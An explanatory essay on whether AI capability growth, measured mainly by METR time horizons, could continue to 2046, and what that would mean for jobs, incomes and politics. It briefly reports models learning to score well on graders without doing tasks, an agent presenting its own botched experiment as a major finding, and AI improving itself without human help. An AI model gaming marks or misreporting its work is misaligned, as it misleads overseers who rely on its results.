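# Two decades of exponential AI progress: how jobs, politics and institutions might adjust, compared with a plateau

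## The question and the terms it needs

In the 2020s, artificial intelligence (AI) mostly means large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write, and produce computer code. Agents are the same models with tools and permissions that let them work through a long job without a person prompting each step. On several measures, the abilities of these systems have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. A quantity grows exponentially when it doubles in equal stretches of time. Something that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years and about a million times larger after twenty, so assuming that the trend will continue is a far stronger assumption over two decades than over two years.

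The question is what strain AI progress would put on workers, governments and politics if the trend continued until about 2046, and how that strain would differ if progress reached a plateau, meaning a lasting levelling-off, before then. Nobody knows which will happen. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review initiated by governments and guided by more than 100 experts, covers only the years to 2030 and still finds three paths plausible: progress slows or flattens because data or energy runs short, keeps its recent pace, or accelerates dramatically because AI starts to speed up AI research.

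### AI in December 2026

Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that in four years models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Amodei runs one of those companies, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes a longer project, in which dozens of agents worked for 11 days under one researcher and wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which humans first proved in the 1990s.

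AI has also solved famous mathematical problems that humans had not. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a prize question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to a Live Science article that month, *"Why would you ruin your career?"* Credit for the solution is disputed, but a computer has checked the proof.

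OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Firms are further behind, with only a quarter of US business establishments using AI, according to a Census Bureau survey cited in IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). US unemployment was low in November, at 4%.

### From capability to politics

The difference between capability and adoption explains why those last two figures look odd beside the first few. Capability is what an AI system can do in tests, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Adoption is the actual use of AI in firms, households and government. Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher who studies the economics of automation, described the steps between them in a 2026 Goldman Sachs podcast. The first is whether AI could do the task if it had all the right information, and the second is whether anyone can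 give it that information. An AI that checks in patients at a doctor's office, for example, needs access to private records to give any medical advice, and somebody has to build and secure that access. The third is cost, because a system accurate enough for the job may be too expensive to run. Thompson expects large businesses to automate before small ones, and many minor uses to come late or never.

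Adoption changes which tasks people do and how many people a firm hires. This changes incomes, which in turn change politics. Amodei linked incomes to politics in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), where he argued that democracy's balance of power rests on "the average person having leverage through creating economic value". A population that employers no longer need would have less leverage. Governments can in turn slow adoption or soften its effect on incomes by taxing AI use, subsidising jobs or restricting the technology.

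Each link has its own speed. Capability has moved a long way within four years. Goldman's economists assume that firms will need around ten years to adopt AI widely. After past waves of labour-saving technology, the extra unemployment took about two years to fade. Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act at all, and he thinks AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a whole country of geniuses in that time. In NDTV Profit's *AI Could Triple Unemployment In Next Decade, Warns Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu* (2026), Acemoglu, an MIT economist, says the first phase of the Industrial Revolution took roughly 80 years, and he sees the AI transformation happening within one or two, across many sectors at once. That pace fits capability much better than adoption, given that three quarters of US establishments don't use AI yet.

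Stress here means the difference between these speeds. For example, a call-centre worker might lose their job in April, a month after their employer installs an AI system. If retraining takes two years and Congress takes five to create a new benefit for people in that position, the worker spends most of that time waiting for these responses to take effect, even if they all eventually work.

Under continued exponential growth the gap can keep reopening, because AI may reach an occupation while a worker is still retraining for it. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says in Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* that AI may end up "chasing everyone who's chasing jobs". Under a plateau the slower links at least have a fixed level of AI capability to adjust to. They may still need a long time, since firms would go on installing what already exists, and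 electricity took decades to reshape the businesses that bought it. A plateau in 2030 would therefore not end the disruption that year, but a welder or a legislator could learn what AI can do and expect that knowledge to stay current.

### Tasks, jobs and who gets the income

A task is one kind of recurring work, like checking a contract or writing down a patient's medical history. A job is a bundle of tasks that one person gets paid to do. A nurse takes histories, but also changes dressings, calms relatives and fills in forms. AI can therefore take over a task without removing the job, and the effect on the worker depends on which task goes. Thompson's two examples are taxi drivers and proofreaders. Satellite navigation took over the most expert part of taxi driving, knowing the routes, so many more people could do the work. Pay fell and the number of drivers rose. Spell-checkers took over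 the least expert part of proofreading. Fewer people could do the remaining work on structure and argument, which was harder and paid better.

Automation is AI doing a task in place of a worker, as when a system reviews a routine lease and no lawyer reads it. Augmentation is AI helping a worker do the task, as when a lawyer reads the lease while AI flags the unusual clauses. Both can save the same amount of money, but they differ in who is paid for the work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) builds this difference into a model of the US economy. In the model, when AI automates one instance of a task, the whole wage for that instance goes to the machine's owner, however little the firm saves by switching.

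Economists watch the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, because it can fall even as total income grows. It is about 60% in the United States, and the owners of capital get the rest. Suppose a bakery has $100 left after paying for flour and power, of which $60 goes to the bakers and $40 to the owner. If the owner buys a machine that does one baker's work, the bakery might have $110 left and pay the bakers $50, so the labour share would drop from 60% to about 45%. Across the whole economy, a lower labour share need not mean lower wages, because a smaller share of a much larger total can be more money.

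The model also includes an estimate of the gap between capability and adoption. In its middle case for 2030, AI affects 30% of the economy's tasks, but people use it only 40% of the times those tasks come up. AI therefore takes part in 12% of the work (0.30 × 0.40), and a headline that used the 30% figure would overstate its presence by a factor of 2.5.

Two more measures count people rather than money. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force (people who have a job or are looking for one) who are looking for work. The participation rate is the share of all adults who are in the labour force. In a town of 100 adults where 60 work, 3 are looking for work and 37 do neither, unemployment is 3 out of 63, or 4.8%, and participation is 63%. If two of the three job-seekers give up looking, unemployment falls to 1 out of 61, or 1.6%, even though nobody has found a job. Of the two rates,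 only participation, which falls to 61%, shows that something went wrong. Slow technological pressure on older office workers could produce a similar pattern, so a stable unemployment rate is less reassuring than it seems.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a statement about what will probably happen, like a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. A scenario describes what would follow if something happened, such as which streets would flood if a river rose two metres. It doesn't include a probability, and an engineer can find it useful without thinking the flood is likely.

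Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. US GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI under modest change, 8.3% higher under substantial change and 32% higher under extreme change. Modest change raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. Under extreme change, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work (management, professional, sales and office jobs), and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The model stops at 2030, largely because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics. Any picture of 2046 therefore extends 16 years beyond one of the more careful models available and deserves less confidence.

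Public debate often mixes the two kinds of statement, sometimes within one person's remarks. Acemoglu told Goldman Sachs that he expects net job losses below 2 to 4% over the next five years. He also told *60 Minutes* that US unemployment could triple within a decade, which from today's 4% would mean about 12%. These statements are compatible because the first is his forecast and the second is a worst case in which policymakers and businesses do nothing.

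### Why the estimates lie so far apart

The best-known disagreement has the same problem, but the two sides are still far apart. In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Three months later, Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) estimated that unemployment would rise by half a percentage point during the transition. Amodei said "could" and gave no probability, while the bank gave a baseline and tested other assumptions around it. Even so, the rise he warned of is more than ten times the bank's estimate. The bank equates 9% of US workers with 15 million people, so half a point is roughly 800,000 more people out of work, while a 10% rate is nearly 17 million in total. Transformer notes that US unemployment has stayed above 10% for an extended period only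 during the Great Depression.

Goldman bases its figure on past episodes, in which each percentage point of productivity growth from technology temporarily raised the US unemployment rate by about 0.3 points. The bank expects AI to lift productivity by a total of 15%. Over ten years that is about 1.5 points a year, and 1.5 × 0.3 gives 0.45, close to the published half point. On the same baseline, 6–7% of workers lose their jobs over the whole period (3% to 14% under other assumptions), but most find new work soon enough that few are unemployed at any one time.

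The weak assumption in that calculation is that the job losses take ten years. Joseph Briggs, who co-leads the bank's global economics team, made this point in remarks that California Insider reported in 2025. If the same 7% lost their jobs within one to three years, he said, unemployment would rise by 2 to 2.5 points, four or five times the increase if the losses were spread over ten years. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Briggs has raised the estimate to as many as 9% of workers and now expects the losses to be concentrated in recessions, when firms have historically done most of their automating.

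Speed alone does not account for the difference between 2.5 points and Amodei's range. To reach his range, AI must also be a different kind of technology, able to learn the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move to. Amodei argues that AI replicates human cognition broadly, so it may inherently cause lasting job loss. Goldman replies that about 60% of US workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940, and that every past prediction of machines ending the need for labour has been wrong. This record is good evidence about machines that did one kind of thing, but weaker evidence about a system that keeps acquiring new skills. How much weaker depends on whether capability keeps growing, which is the point in question.

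Some of the disagreement has more ordinary causes. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two influential 2024 papers, one by Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, that put different inputs into the same formula and reached very different results. Individuals also change their forecasts. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Amodei suggested in May 2026 that if AI did 90% of a job, people might expand into the other 10% and produce ten times as much. A month later he was again warning of lasting job losses. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that July that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment.

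McCrory also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which explains why we cannot yet tell from the data whether AI's effects will stay small or become extreme. The small changes seen so far fit the early years of both futures equally well. Almost all of the divergence between the paper's three scenarios comes after 2027.

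## How exponential growth in AI capability is measured

We can't yet tell from economic data whether the AI transition will be small or extreme, so people who say that AI is growing exponentially mostly point to tests of capability. Ordinary tests are bad at showing exponential growth because their scores can't go above 100%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020 with questions on everything from genetics to international law, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% five years later. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can honestly score much above 93% (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), and a model a hundred times better than GPT-4.1 would get roughly the same score.

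METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures AI capability by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a person.

### Timing people, then testing models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the one shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a trading simulation run up to 30 times faster takes a full working day.

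METR got most of its human task times by hiring skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, and asking them to work as fast as they could. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. AI agents then get the same tasks and generally the same instructions. Each agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores every attempt.

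For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the chance of success for a task of any length:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon is roughly five times shorter than the 50% horizon, which puts β near 0.86. A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed at about 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks. On the same curve, its 99% horizon would be only about 35 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

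A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate is an average, and an AI does much better on some two-hour tasks than on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded at about a third of tasks around that length, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

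The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date. The horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019, four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is a little over 14 doublings in seven years, or one about every six months. If each step up the vertical axis multiplies the horizon by the same amount, exponential growth appears as a straight line, and METR's points lie close to one.

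### The doubling time keeps getting shorter

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about seven months and suspected that it had shortened in 2024. In January 2026, METR repeated the exercise with 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, close to the earlier estimate. It was 131 days for models released since 2023, with an error range of 107 to 161 days, and 89 days for models released since 2024. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

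Some of that acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Switching to the new set lowered the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper even though the models are the same. But the old tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024, so a good part of the speed-up had appeared before METR changed the tasks.

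METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

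Estimates for the newest models are very uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set, which take people about 30 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

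The obvious fix is to use longer tasks, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to do it. Only five of METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times, and the rest have estimates. The November update adds much longer tasks, also with estimated times, so the top of the chart now depends heavily on informed guesses about how long a person would take.

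### Twenty more years of doubling

Suppose the 12-hour horizon of early 2026 is right and keeps doubling every seven months. Over 20 years, or 240 months, it would double 240 / 7 = 34.3 times, growing by a factor of about 21 billion to about 250 billion hours. At 2,000 hours to a working year, a single task of that length would take roughly 125 million working years, about what the whole US workforce works in nine months. The shorter doubling times give far larger numbers.

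| Doubling time | Doublings by 2046 | Task length in 2046 (working years) | Horizon passes a 40-year career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 34 | 125 million | mid-2033 |
| 131 days | 56 | 370 trillion | autumn 2030 |
| 3.6 months | 67 | 700 quadrillion | end of 2029 |

It would take today's US workforce about four billion years to get through the task in the bottom row.

Over this period, the doubling time matters much more than the starting point. If the 12-hour starting point were ten times too high, each date in the last column would come 23 months later at the slow rate, or one year later at the fast rate. METR's error range for the seven-month figure, 162 to 223 days, gives between 33 and 45 doublings by 2046, and twelve extra doublings make the 2046 projection about 4,000 times larger.

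If METR's time horizon keeps growing exponentially, it will exceed the length of any task METR could measure long before 2046. Once the horizon is longer than a career, no one could finish the task alone, so METR couldn't time a person doing it. A team could finish it, but teams do big jobs by splitting them up, and METR counts only tasks that can't be trivially split. Under its rules, solving a thousand one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times. It is hard to imagine a job that takes millions of years and can't be broken into smaller ones.

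The time a task takes also varies with who does it. When METR timed people on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Such a spread makes it hard to give even a task of a few hours a single length. The length of a task of several years would depend on who did it, what they learned along the way and how the project was organised, so a single figure would mean little.

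Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts of AI's software ability from a month earlier already felt much too conservative. AI Productivity, a technology site, reports that she went on to predict time horizons of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026, and said that at that scale "the whole concept of time horizon starts to break down".

### Benchmarks against real work

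METR's tasks are more self-contained than the work in most jobs, since they come with full instructions and require no knowledge of colleagues' earlier decisions. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and warns that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI automate all jobs.

AI companies have started to publish figures from their own staff's work, which is much messier. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often its coding agents succeeded at researchers' requests. An AI system sorted the requests by how long they would have taken a person and judged the outcomes, leaving out sessions where the result was unclear. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

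OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November follow-up with the same main title, reported that between March and October agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

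In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam used these data and a similar chart from Google to estimate 80% horizons of about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Horizons predicted from benchmark scores were 41 times longer than his estimate for Google and 33 times longer than his estimate for OpenAI. He argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than it would have on the METR trend.

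A rough calculation from OpenAI's own percentages shows a similar pattern. Fitting METR's kind of curve through the two March figures puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes and the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes. The October figures give a little over two hours and about 16 minutes. So the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace, while the 80% horizon barely grew. The exact minutes are unreliable, because each curve rests on only two points and the 80% figures extend it well below the shortest task it includes. But the contrast between the two horizons fits Naam's argument, and it matters for employment because employers care about the work an agent reliably gets right. METR's own 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the contrast may come from messy work that its tasks don't capture.

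Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results against the standards Epoch applies to employees. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The highest-scoring models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

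Hong and colleagues count 65% of the pieces of work as failures, because a manager would have rejected them or sent them back. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as a major finding about those models. A person checking the work would have to notice the mistake before fixing it, which takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that led Epoch's index of general capability, and none met the employee standard.

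Rubric scores can rise gradually while the effect on a job comes suddenly. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A person still has to fix a chart that meets 90% of the standard, but can move to other work once the model's charts usually meet all of it.

Results on freelance projects have improved much faster. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real projects that professionals were paid to complete, in areas like architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with the professional's work, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*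 later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

That is about four doublings in just over a year, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the gains are limited to coding tests. Fable 5.2 also fell short at Epoch, but both results can be right, because a freelance client writes a brief and gets a file back, while much of the work inside an organisation depends on knowing what it did before and why. An illustrator who sells single images online may therefore be much more exposed to automation than an in-house designer with the same skills.

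### Tasks that a computer can mark

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He objects to the small, unrepresentative group of people METR timed, but mainly to the tasks. Because a program must be able to grade them, the tasks exclude work where people disagree about what a good result would be. They also involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, and mistakes made along the way seldom have consequences.

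This matters more because progress on easily marked tasks may not carry over to the rest. AI companies now train their models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever worked. This suits code and mathematics, where a computer can check millions of answers, much better than choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for years whether the choice was good. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that other work may not have sped up as much.

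In November, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers judge the results, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The researchers found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and called for much more work on such tasks.

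There is some evidence against Witkin's stronger claim. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the task was novel or the environment kept changing. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. METR has since found similar exponential trends in other fields, with different horizons. The objection is therefore stronger against reading a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of anybody's job than against the idea that ability is growing quickly in many kinds of work. But the messiness test covered models only up to early 2025, and even its messiest tasks had answers that a program could mark. It is still unclear whether judgment, which is a large part of management and professional work, is improving at the same pace.

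### What could keep growing until 2046

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially. That would require a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. Hours of human work aren't such a scale, because going from one-hour to two-hour tasks counts as one doubling whether it is a small step for a model or needs a new skill.

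Lewis is right that the word "exponential" describes the measure and not the AI. But a policymaker worried about jobs needs only the share of paid work that AI can do to a professional standard, not a scale of pure capability. That share can't grow exponentially for long, because it can't exceed 100%. The Remote Labor Index, at 41.3%, has room for just over one more doubling. If it flattened at 95%, the chart would show a plateau, but freelancers would face AI that could do nearly all the work the index measures.

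METR has also tried measuring AI capability by budget, which can keep growing after the time horizon stops making sense, since a project can have a billion-dollar budget even if no one person could do it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement for the same cost. Below it, the AI is cheaper. METR tried the metric on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300.

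For work and incomes, "the exponential continues" can sensibly mean that AI keeps taking on new kinds of paid work at roughly the recent pace, becoming cheaper and more reliable at each, until little is left that only people can do. The pace might also rise. Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, mainly by using AI in its own research. Even at the slow seven-month rate, the software horizon passes the length of a whole career by 2033. For most of the two decades to 2046, continued progress would then depend on work that METR's chart has never covered, such as running a team or caring for a patient.

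## Whether capability could keep growing exponentially until 2046

AI companies improve their models by buying chips, electricity, data and researchers' time. Most of these inputs have also grown exponentially, which is the simplest explanation of why time horizons have. For capability to keep doubling until 2046, the inputs must keep growing for another 20 years, or companies must get much more out of each unit.

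### Chips, electricity, data and ideas

Computing power, or compute, is the number of arithmetic operations a company can use for AI. Companies divide it among training models, testing new ideas and serving customers. Epoch AI has found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year after 2010. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch's Jaime Sevilla and colleagues examined what might stop this trend by 2030. They concluded that a training run about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would probably be feasible by then, an increase as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They expected electricity and chip production to be the first constraints.

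Electricity supply is slow to expand because power plants and transmission lines take years to build. In *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that the largest training run of 2030 would draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts, and that this demand was more than doubling every year. A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt. If a run needed 10 gigawatts in 2030 and the requirement doubled each year, by 2036 a run would need more than the roughly 500 gigawatts the whole United States now uses on average. Companies can spread a run over several sites or build abroad, but this would delay the limit by only a few years if demand kept doubling annually.

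The most advanced chips come from very few factories, so a war or a trade dispute could cut the supply. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, describes five imagined futures for policymakers, and in one of them progress slows after 2028 for this reason. Price could also limit growth. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has drawn attention to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that compute may become ten or more times as expensive, because AI systems will use it so productively that buyers bid up the price.

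Training data may run short for some kinds of work before others. Epoch AI researchers have estimated that, on current trends, models will use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning gets around this shortage, since a model can practise on new problems as long as something can mark its answers. But each kind of work needs its own marking program, and models often learn to get high marks without doing the task. In one scenario in *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, this problem and a shortage of good text stop progress. If data does become the limit, models might keep improving at mathematics and coding for years while getting little better at running a hospital ward.

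Better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a recent example, and Epoch AI attributes the acceleration it found largely to them. Some of that gain may not repeat, because companies began reinforcement learning with a small share of their compute and could raise that share much faster than the total. Once the share is large, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute. Nobody knows when good ideas will run out, but researchers need experiments to find out which ones work, so a company short of chips will test fewer ideas.

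### Spending would overtake the economy by about 2032

All of these inputs cost money. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) puts the four companies' capital spending at about $410 billion in 2025. By October 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total up to $740 billion, about 80% more than in 2025.

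Suppose spending keeps growing by 80% a year, while US GDP starts at about $32 trillion in 2026 and grows by 5% a year, including inflation:

| Year | Spending by the four companies | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.74 trillion | 2% |
| 2028 | $2.4 trillion | 7% |
| 2030 | $7.9 trillion | 20% |
| 2032 | $25.6 trillion | 60% |
| 2033 | $46 trillion | 103% |

On this trend, the four companies' spending would exceed today's US GDP in late 2032. The trend would have to break well before then, because by 2030 the companies would be spending more than all US private investment, which is a little under a fifth of GDP and covers everything from houses to factories. These dates are approximate, since the companies build some of their data centres abroad and spend part of the money on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. But halving the starting figure would delay the 2032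 date by little more than a year.

Faster economic growth wouldn't make much difference either. Even if GDP grew by 15% a year from now on, spending would overtake it only about a year and a half later than in the table. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that even with an explosion in capabilities, growth of 4–5% a year is a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and rates above 10% are extremely unlikely.

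Revenue has grown quickly enough to keep investors interested. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate early in 2026. More revenue pays for more compute, which makes better products. But the size of the economy limits customers' budgets, and growth has since slowed at OpenAI, one of the two largest companies. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) reports annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

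Slower spending wouldn't necessarily mean a plateau, because chips keep improving. Epoch AI has found that a dollar buys roughly 30% more AI computing each year. At that rate, compute would double about every 10 months if spending grew by 80% a year, and about every 27 months if spending grew only as fast as the economy, at 5%.

In *Long Tasks, Expert Developers, and the Work Between Benchmarks*, a talk published by AI Engineer, Joel Becker of METR asked how much later AI would reach a given time horizon if compute growth slowed around 2028 and capability growth slowed in proportion. Using the figures above, the time horizon would double every 19 months from 2028 instead of every seven. It would pass the length of a 40-year career at the end of 2042 rather than in mid-2033. In 2046 it would be about 160 working years, compared with 125 million working years if it kept doubling every seven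 months.

That is still exponential growth, and a task that takes 160 working years is still enormous. For workers, the main difference would be that AI took nine years longer to reach a career-length task. The calculation may be too pessimistic if capability depends less on compute than is assumed in Becker's question, or too optimistic if chips stop improving at 30% a year as they approach physical limits.

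### AI research done by AI

A company that can't afford ten times as many chips might get ten times as much out of the ones it has if it had enough good researchers, and AI could do those researchers' work. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and builds its own successor with no human help, and the successor does the same. People who expect exponential or faster growth after spending slows mostly rely on this argument, which holds only if four things are true.

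The most obvious reason capability could keep growing is that AI can do the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Tom's Hardware reports two more of Anthropic's figures. Claude's success rate on the hardest and vaguest coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. On a recurring test of making training code run faster, the best result went from a threefold speed-up in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026.

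METR's agents made a far smaller gain in the model-training contest that METR used to try out its expenditure horizon. Since May 2024, volunteers there had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. The agents started from the volunteers' 78th record and could spend up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder reports that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original.

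These results probably differ so much because the code was in different states at the start. Unpolished code has many easy improvements left, and the volunteers had already found most of those in theirs. Research at a leading AI company includes both kinds of work, but sustained exponential growth depends on still finding improvements after the easy ones are gone. METR's test predates GPT-6, so today's models might do much better.

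Extra research labour must also speed up progress when compute doesn't grow with it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses a simple formula for this:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI made every researcher four times as productive and compute stayed the same, software progress would go about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the effect on overall AI progress lower, at about 1.75 times. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa made a compatible guess that overall research would go twice as fast once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. He thought Anthropic's researchers were plausibly more than twice as productive already, but warned that the eightfold rise in code could mislead, because AI may write longer code for the same result,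 or people may be producing code of little value, partly because it's fun.

In Greenblatt's formula, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Other formulas don't allow this, because an experiment that needs a month of chip time takes a month however clever its designer is. Under one estimate of how badly labour substitutes for compute, unlimited AI researchers could make progress only about four times as fast. That can't be right in general, because the same formula would imply that a company starting with a single slow researcher could only quadruple its pace by adding billions of brilliant ones. The formula may describe small changes well and still be useless for very large ones, which nobody has observed.

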